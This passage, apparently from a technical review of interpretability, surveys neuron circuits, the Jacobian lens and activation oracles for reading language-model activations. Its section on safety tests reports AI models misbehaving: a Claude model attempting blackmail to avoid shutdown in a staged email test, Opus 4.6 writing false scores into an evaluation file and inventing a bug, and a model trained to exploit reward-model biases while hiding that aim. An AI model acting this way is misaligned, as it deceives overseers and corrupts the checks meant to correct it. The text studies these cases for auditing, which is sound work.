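Here $m$ is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, and "nothing" is the model with all the units averaged out. This sense of faithfulness is narrower than faithfulness in a translation, since it doesn't evaluate labels. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B brought faithfulness close to 1, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

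Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues used a better method for estimating how much each neuron contributes.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment. An automatic search found 257 neurons that contributed noticeably to the answer. Using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, the researchers picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in a different model with a different method. Strengthening or weakening any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Without the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another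 state. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions were so meaningful, so the example doesn't show that the other 234 are as easy to read. Even some of the chosen neurons have descriptions that don't explain their role. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", which isn't enough to guess its part in this answer.

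### Back to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons were readable all along. On this account, the well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share. InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret, but its architecture was the cause. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

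During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last of these look unrelated unless you know that the neuron learned "diy" in between. If this is typical, neurons with several meanings mostly get them by building on earlier ones, so the meanings are connected by the neuron's history. Superposition, in contrast, would combine concepts just because they rarely occur together.

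Each neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activity. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their small model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and Bills and colleagues counted about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. The difference is due partly to better models and tools and partly to different criteria. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

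Many specialists were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

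Goodfire's technical results followed in November. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, known as experts. When they switched off the least active 92.2% of expert neurons at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role.

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) suggests that this doesn't make the whole model easy to read. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for a person to read even if every neuron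 had an accurate label. On the model that Goodfire used, including an always-on expert that Tigges and colleagues had left alone raises the share that survives Goodfire's own rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

Shone and Dunlap defend neurons by looking at what each one adds to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact mostly represent concepts related to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons on practical tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they worked about as well as trained methods for steering.

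A dictionary of activations is still necessary. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many features into the residual stream, where space is limited, but not into the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If so, both camps could be right about different parts of the model. A neuron's label describes one thing that one layer added, but an activation is the sum of everything the layers so far have added, so someone who has only the sum must still separate it into its parts.

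### Who bit whom

Even if a dictionary had perfect labels and left nothing out, its list of active features would not show who bit whom in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", because both sentences contain the same concepts. Adding entries for "biter" and "bitten" doesn't help, since both sentences have one of each. In a real model, the lists at the last word would differ a little, because that word is "man" in one sentence and "dog" in the other. But a reader who used this difference would be working out the meaning from the word order, which was already in the text.

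One solution is to have entries for things in roles. Say the model uses four numbers, the first two for the biter and the last two for the bitten, with (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a man:

$$\text{dog bit man} = (1, 0, 0, 1), \qquad \text{man bit dog} = (0, 1, 1, 0)$$

A sparse autoencoder could learn "dog as biter" and "man as bitten" and tell the sentences apart. But it would need an entry for every noun in every role, and only the labels would connect "dog as biter" with "dog as bitten". Giving each complete event its own entry would require even more entries. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, there are 100 billion combinations of who did what to whom, about 3,000 times the number of entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

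Adding features together may not combine their meanings. Some researchers expect, for example, that "feedback in an informal style" is the sum of a vector for feedback and one for informality. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a counterexample with two vectors that each steer a model toward a particular task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated one. Another vector steered the model toward four different tasks depending only on the vector's length. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so they show that a sum can have a different effect from its parts, but not that features combine this way in ordinary use. A translator therefore can't assume that reading each feature separately is enough.

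Some experiments reveal how models actually keep track of who goes with what. In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt gave models short texts that placed one person in one country and a second person in another, such as Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. They found that the activations were approximately sums of a content vector and a tag:

$$h(\text{Alice}) \approx a + e_1, \quad h(\text{France}) \approx c + r_1, \quad h(\text{Bob}) \approx a' + e_2, \quad h(\text{Thailand}) \approx c' + r_2$$

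The tags $e_1$ and $r_1$ belong together, as do $e_2$ and $r_2$. When the researchers swapped the tags on the two names and changed nothing else, the models placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. This passes the intervention test, but a feature list would miss the link between each person and their country. The best label for $e_1$ might be "first person mentioned", which is true but doesn't include where Alice lives. Finding that out requires comparing the activation at "Alice" with the one at "France" and knowing which tags match.

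Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported in 2025 that tags based on order become unreliable in the middle of longer lists, where models also find an item through the content of its partner. For "Ann loves pie", a model asked who loves pie could look for the name paired with "pie".

Knowing that a sentence involves a dog, a man and a bite doesn't tell you who bit whom. Denning and colleagues (2025) compared activations for sentences that differed in their grammar or in who did what to whom. In the four models they studied, the similarity between two activations depended on grammar and hardly at all on the roles, whereas people's judgments of similarity did depend on the roles. They also found little sign of the roles in any subset of the activations' numbers, but did find them in some attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier words each position takes information from. If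 this holds for other models, then part of a model's representation of "the dog bit the man" is in the links between positions, and a translator that reads one activation at a time will have trouble finding it.

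## Reading activations as single words: the Jacobian lens

A sparse autoencoder produces directions without names, and someone has to label them afterwards. A language model already has one set of named directions, in the fixed matrix that scores every token at the last layer. The logit lens uses this matrix as a translator. It takes an activation $h_\ell$ from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

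$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list of words. But a middle layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one the last layer reads. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models.

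### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in an activation changes the final-layer activations, both at the same position and at every later one. For small changes this relation is close to linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The J-lens averages these matrices over many positions and a thousand prompts:

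$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The change happens at position $t$ and its effect appears at $t'$. Each layer gets a single matrix $J_\ell$, which stands in for all the layers after it. To read an activation, the J-lens multiplies it by this matrix and then continues as the logit lens does:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{logit lens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

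Imagine a model with two-number activations and a vocabulary of two words. The last layer scores "spider" by the first number and "table" by the second. A middle layer stores the concept of a spider in the second number, and later layers exchange the two. The logit lens would read the middle-layer activation (0, 2) as "table". The J-lens first applies

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

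and reads it correctly as "spider".

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept with how the model is using it in that prompt. Suppose a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has. A small push toward "spider" might raise the score of "spider" by 1 and the score of "8" by 3. If the prompt asked what the animal eats, the same push might raise "spider" by 1 and "flies" by 3. Over thirty prompts that each ask something different, the average for "spider" is still 1, while "8" and "flies" fall to 0.1. The average therefore singles out the word that the activation makes the model more likely to say in general. Gurnee and colleagues call such content verbalizable, meaning that the model could put it into words if the occasion arose, whether or not it does so now.

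They compared lenses on six kinds of prompt that require the model to work out a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens did worst, because it trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output and so tends to skip to the answer. On a question whose steps were "color", "Mars" and "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed all three in order. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, so a lens that predicts the output well isn't necessarily good at recovering the steps before it.

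### Cones, not a subspace

In each layer, the lens associates every token with a direction, called the token's J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of all activations formed by adding a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25, each multiplied by a positive number.

The J-space is small because it allows sums of only a few J-lens vectors at a time. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so sums of unlimited J-lens vectors could reach any activation. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace, like a flat sheet inside a three-dimensional room, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points. For example, with three J-lens vectors in two dimensions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and only one allowed at a time, the J-space is three rays from the origin. Both (2, 0) and (−1, 1.73) lie on a ray, but their sum, (1, 1.73), doesn't.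 With 25 vectors at a time, the rays become a vast collection of overlapping cones.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache make the same point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Their theory of conscious access in people inspired the original paper's comparison to a global workspace, but the paper takes no position on whether models experience anything.

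Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space part of an activation as the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder as the difference between that point and the activation. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active above chance. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

Several active words can reflect one idea, so 25 active words usually represent fewer than 25 ideas. After Claude read only "shark", the list included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once, counting all the middle layers together, and one or two in any single layer. A translation that turned every word in the readout into a separate claim would therefore contain far too many claims.

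### Soccer, spiders and France

The J-lens's ranked list of plausible words could reflect a decision made elsewhere in the model. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude answered "Rugby".

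The method partly guarantees this result, because the J-lens selects vectors for their effect on output. The researchers therefore built new concept vectors from Claude's activations after requests such as "Tell me about soccer". The J-space part of these vectors accounted for only 6–7% of their variance. The researchers then repeated the swap with the J-space part and the remainder separately, scaled to the same size.

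The researchers ran a similar test on questions with an unstated middle step. For example, when the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. For the comparison in the table, they again built the concept vectors without the J-lens.

| What the researchers swapped | New item reaches Claude's top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changes as expected |
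|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder affects the answer mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth than swapping the answers themselves, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8". This makes it less likely that the "spider" vector contained a little of "8" and the swap changed the answer directly. As in the Dallas experiment, the changed answers are good evidence for the English label.

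Swaps don't always work. The researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in sixteen kinds of question, such as those about the capital or language of France. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

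### Writing Spanish without using "Spanish"

In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a passage in Spanish. When asked, Claude said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact.

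"Spanish" appeared in the readout in all these cases. A translation that included it would accurately describe what the activation carried, but wouldn't show whether Claude was using that representation for the task.

A translator that relied on the J-lens could also miss information that the model is using. Claude automatically tracks how many characters a line contains so that it can break lines at the right width. During this task, no numbers appeared in the readout, and changing the J-lens strengths for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of the line, numbers appeared, and the same change altered its answer from 46 to 65.

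To measure the J-space's role more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to write. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude still answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its math performance fell far less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could use the written text in place of the suppressed J-space.

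### Silent words in safety tests

These results matter for auditing because some of the reasoning an auditor wants to see seems to pass through the J-space. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. When Claude read about the affair, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", and when it read the shutdown notice, the lens showed "threat" and "survival". Early in the prompt, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that Claude had recognized the situation as staged.

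Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words of this second kind, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "testing". The share of runs in which Claude wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Claude usually still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. Its suspicion that it was being tested was therefore only one cause of its good behavior.

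In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the scores. The J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) interprets "realistic" as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the false data look plausible, which is a reasonable guess, though the lens output was only the word itself.

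The same word can also accompany very different attitudes. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to express suspicion about the scenario. In another audit, it appeared when Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug and present it as a discovery. An auditor can only distinguish these cases by reading the transcript.

A more controlled test used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word. But the researchers running the test knew the aim in advance, so they knew which words to count. The two words also appeared among many ordinary ones, such as "assistant" and "chat".

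The J-space also offers a way to change behavior. If a model reasons with concepts that it might put into words, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They paused Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on ethical principles. Later they asked it to report on work in which an agent had invented a bug. The training lowered its dishonesty score on this task from 0.25 to 0.07, even without a pause for reflection. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

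### Content without a ready word

The J-space divides an activation into a small part that the model can readily put into words and a much larger part that it can't. The two parts can disagree. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout, but the output of a probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. A translation that took "python" to mean "this code is in Python" would have mistaken something imagined for a belief. Conversely, a real past-tense sentence strongly activated a similar probe for tense, but the word "past" ranked far down the J-lens readout.

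Content that is unverbalizable in this sense may still be describable in English. Claude can say "This line has 46 characters" when asked, and many sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space have readable labels, such as one for the variable in a loop that counts down. But this content lacks a direct link to the model's own words. Pushing an activation along the J-lens vector for "spider" should make the model more likely to say "spider", so anyone can test that translation. A label for the rest of the activation, and the evidence that the label is right, must come from another source.

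This suggests that only part of a model's state may be faithfully translatable. The rest could matter to an auditor, because a well-practiced harmful habit might be as automatic as the model's placement of line breaks. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports using a verbalizer to read the non-J-space part of concept vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and finding that this part affected the model even when it denied noticing anything. If this result holds up, the model's own reports are not a reliable way to learn what the J-lens misses.

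### One token at a time

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appeared in the readout as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried an extension, the template lens, which builds a vector for a whole word from the average activation just before the model would write it. They could use it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the template lens tends to skip to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone must choose its vocabulary in advance.

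A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how these concepts relate. In the same set of invited responses, Patrick Butlin and colleagues suggest that the model's actual concepts may not match tokens at all. It might have a single concept for "dog", "Dog" and "chien", but separate concepts for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. The J-lens would then blur the distinction needed to tell who bit whom in "the dog bit the man".

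In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers hold little that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian can't read what they hold. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a different way to calculate the derivatives. This gives clearer early readouts and finds some concepts the J-lens misses, so the noise seems to come at least partly from the J-lens itself.

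The J-lens also describes only first-order effects, meaning what a small change does on average. Large changes, or changes whose effect depends on context, may behave differently. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives when the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear readout and how nonlinear effects make the two differ. The approximation does well in at least one practical test. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers added J-lens vectors to activations about halfway through 19 open models. In 18 of them, 92–100% of the words tried became the top candidate when their vector was added. This is strong evidence that adding a vector can make a model favor a word, but weaker evidence that a word in a readout is correct.

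### Tests on other models

Neel Nanda, another invited commentator, reports that the core claims also held on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives some access to it, but expects the method to produce both false positives and misses. Nanda would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses for an audit.

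Whether the J-lens outperforms the logit lens depends on the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for an unstated intermediate fact in the activations of several open models. In two Qwen models, the J-lens revealed the fact many layers before the logit lens did. In Gemma, both lenses revealed it only near the output. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both GPT-2 models are far smaller and older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have a comparable J-space.

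Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether the J-lens and the logit lens could reveal hidden behaviors trained into a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to show a hidden behavior in response to a trigger, found the main directions in which its weights had changed, and used the lenses to translate these directions into words. A good translation would rank a word for the behavior near the top. Within single layers, the J-lens usually ranked the right word higher than the logit lens did. It rarely helped when all layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

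A refined version, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations and gives more weight to groups that recover known intermediate steps. It ranked a correct word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew what to look for because they had chosen the hidden behavior. A real auditor would have to notice the revealing word without that knowledge, and then work out what the model was doing with it.

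## Models trained to answer questions about activations

An auditor who finds a suspicious word with the J-lens still has to interpret it. Asking a question about the activation would be easier, and several methods allow this by giving a verbalizer the activation and a question in English. The verbalizer answers in sentences, which can state relations and attitudes that a list of words leaves out. But a language model can answer most questions fluently without any activation, so it is hard to tell how much an answer depends on the activation.

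### An activation in place of a word

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a way to do this without training the verbalizer. To find out what a model represents at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales", one would do the following:

1. Run the target model on the phrase and save the activation at "Wales" from one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
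3. Run the verbalizer, which can be the same model, on the second prompt. At a chosen layer, replace its activation at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the verbalizer continue the text. The prompt has set up a pattern of names and descriptions, so the verbalizer describes whatever now stands in the place of "x".

In Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, activations at the word "Wales" in a phrase naming Diana, Princess of Wales, produced "Country in the United Kingdom" when they came from the first two layers. Layer 5 produced a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 produced Diana's name with the years of her birth and death. The activation at "Wales" apparently incorporates more of the phrase with each layer.

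Other prompts are designed to extract a particular fact, such as "The largest city in x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared such prompts with linear probes on twelve kinds of fact, using GPT-J, an older open model. The prompts did significantly better on six and worse on one. They produced the correct name of a company's chief executive 48% of the time, against 5% for the probe. But the comparison gave the prompts an advantage, because half of the kinds of fact had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing a probe, and a prompt counted as correct if the answer appeared for at least one choice of the layer where the activation was inserted.

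The verbalizer may also have supplied the executive's name from its own knowledge, as in Li and colleagues' example of Alice's country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion point can add information.

SelfIE, which Haozhe Chen and colleagues published the same year, also inserts activations into a prompt for a model to interpret, without training the model for this task.

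### Training a model to read activations

An ordinary language model is not trained to read activations in place of words. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues trained one, the verbalizer, to do so, and called the task LatentQA. They gave an assistant an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained the verbalizer to answer questions from those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The instruction determined the right answer. In some examples the verbalizer received no activations from the instruction itself and had to infer the instruction from its effect on the rest of the conversation.

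In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on more varied data, hoping that the verbalizers would also answer questions unlike those in training. They call these verbalizers oracles. Each oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and training changes only the adapter. A typical prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders for one activation each.

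After its second layer, the oracle adds the activation $v$ to its own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so inserting $v$ = (0, 2) gives (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). Inserting (0, 20) gives the same result. This rescaling keeps activations from different layers in a similar range, but it discards their length. Given the earlier toy activation, (3, 1, 2), an oracle could detect that collapse is twice as strong as Russian names, but not how strong either is.

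The training set had about a million examples from three sources. The first was Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions. The second was seven existing classification datasets, which Karvonen and colleagues rewrote as yes–no questions such as "Is this statement true?" The third and largest, with about 600,000 examples, was a self-supervised task, which needs no human labels and can use any text. The oracle receives the activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test.

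The self-supervised task also trains oracles in text inversion, since recovering the preceding tokens is exactly that.

### Secret words and risky advice

For their main tests, Karvonen and colleagues used models with secrets that don't appear in the text. Cywiński and colleagues had trained twenty models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle only on the original model, then gave it activations from these models and asked for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another task, the prompt contained an encoded instruction that the model followed but would not reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method.

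An oracle can also describe how two models' activations differ. Karvonen and colleagues ran a model trained to give risky financial advice and the original model on the same harmless prompts, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. An auditing agent given the oracle's description of the difference could identify the topic of the training about as well as with an existing method that needed tuning for each task. Oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of the four auditing tasks, where the alternatives included techniques that only prompt the model.

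Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong. They did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles usually give an answer even at low confidence.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Li and colleagues had already asked whether such answers contain anything beyond the input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge. They first looked at the factual questions that earlier work had used as tests, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B then answered the same questions from the reconstruction, which contained some errors, without access to the activations. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of this method, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA, and the ordinary model given the original text.

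| Question about | Verbalizer, from activations | Ordinary model, from reconstructed text | Ordinary model, from real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| A food's country | 45 | 59 | 58 |
| An athlete's position | 66 | 58 | 59 |
| An athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| A product's company | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| A star's constellation | 41 | 42 | 43 |

The three are almost equal on average. The verbalizer could get its score by reconstructing the text and answering from that, although this result doesn't prove that it does. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reveals what the target model has worked out.

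In their second test, Li and colleagues gave the target model facts that the verbalizer lacked. They trained the target model on biographies of invented people, which included details such as each person's country, favorite food and favorite sport. When the facts fitted the names, as when someone with a typically Brazilian name comes from Brazil, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people before training the target model, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. When the names, foods, sports and countries were all made up, both this verbalizer and Patchscopes scored 0% on every question.

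They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts only to the verbalizer. The LatentQA verbalizer then gave the invented answer to between 12% and 45% of questions, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses.

The zeros are hard to interpret because a model that has just read a name may not yet have retrieved that person's favorite food, in which case the activation doesn't contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues' linear probes recovered only 25% of the facts on a related dataset. In their own version, which used shuffled facts, the target models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes–no questions about the same facts, so the models' knowledge of the facts was also fragile. Their oracles named the right attribute about 14%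 of the time on open models, against 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never seen the shuffled facts and couldn't infer them from the names, so at least some of the correct answers must have drawn on the target model's knowledge.

### Why a leading question gets a guess

Every question in an oracle's training data comes with an answer, so training rewards the oracle for always giving one. Ideally, it would weigh the question against the activation by Bayes' rule. For a question $q$, an activation $h$ and a possible answer $a$,

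$$p(a \mid q, h) \;\propto\; p(a \mid q)\; p(h \mid a, q)$$

The first factor on the right is how likely the answer is given only the question. The second is how well the activation fits that answer. If the activation contains nothing relevant, or the oracle can't read it, the second factor is about the same for every answer, and the question alone determines the reply.

Suppose the wording of "Is the model missing any information?" makes "yes" three times as likely as "no", while the activation favors "no" by two to one. The combined odds are 3 to 2 for "yes", so the oracle's most likely answer is wrong. "What is the model uncertain about?" is a worse question because it assumes the model is uncertain about something. The usual safe guess is something like "its calculations", which is true of most math problems.

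In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested Karvonen and colleagues' oracles on Qwen3 models. Nearly half of the replies in one sample were too vague to be wrong, while others were specific but absurd. For example, when the target model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

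Rewording the question is one of several controls that can expose a guess. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target model arithmetic problems and questioned the oracle just before the model answered. The oracle's replies depended on the wording of the question and hardly at all on the problem. When asked whether the model was about to produce a number, it said 10 both when the true answer was −8369 and when it was 138. A differently worded question about the same activations usually got the reply 12.

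Another control is to question the oracle without giving it any activations. Chinese models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. An oracle reported facts that Qwen would not state at least as often without Qwen's activations as with them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen, so it has the same knowledge, and the oracle training had apparently weakened its censorship.

A third option is to keep the question and change the activations. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary detail. They forced the model to write the same neutral words, such as "No, because it's a", in its solutions to both, and gave the oracle only the activations from those words. The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones, and gave the same verdict on both problems in 53 of 54 pairs. It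 never identified what was missing. The test assumes that the model still represented the lack of a necessary detail while writing the neutral words. If it did, this is strong evidence against the oracle.

The last control gives an ordinary model the text without the activations. When the target model was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning, the oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10% of the time. After Jakkli and colleagues excluded cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

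Oracles did much better at detecting a concept that the researchers had added. When Jakkli and colleagues weakly steered a model toward pirates, its text looked normal, but the oracle described it as thinking about the mysteries of the sea. This may help explain why oracles did well on Taboo models, since such narrow training can act much like a constant steering vector. A passing suspicion in an ordinary model may affect its activations much less.

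### Better questions and a benchmark

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traced part of the problem to the LatentQA data, whose questions often ask for details of an instruction that the activations may not contain. This teaches the oracle to guess. For the replacement data, a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The text of the first part was not supposed to reveal the answer, but its activations plausibly could. The correct answer is taken from what the target model went on to write, so if the target model had not settled on it by the time of the split, training still rewards a lucky guess.

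Bauer and colleagues also replaced web text with the target model's own writing in the self-supervised task, gave the oracle activations from five neighboring layers, and doubled the insertion strength. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests that try to rule out text inversion. One test gives the oracle activations from the same words in different contexts, where its answers should differ. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Answers also became more specific, but the specificity score was still only 0.205.

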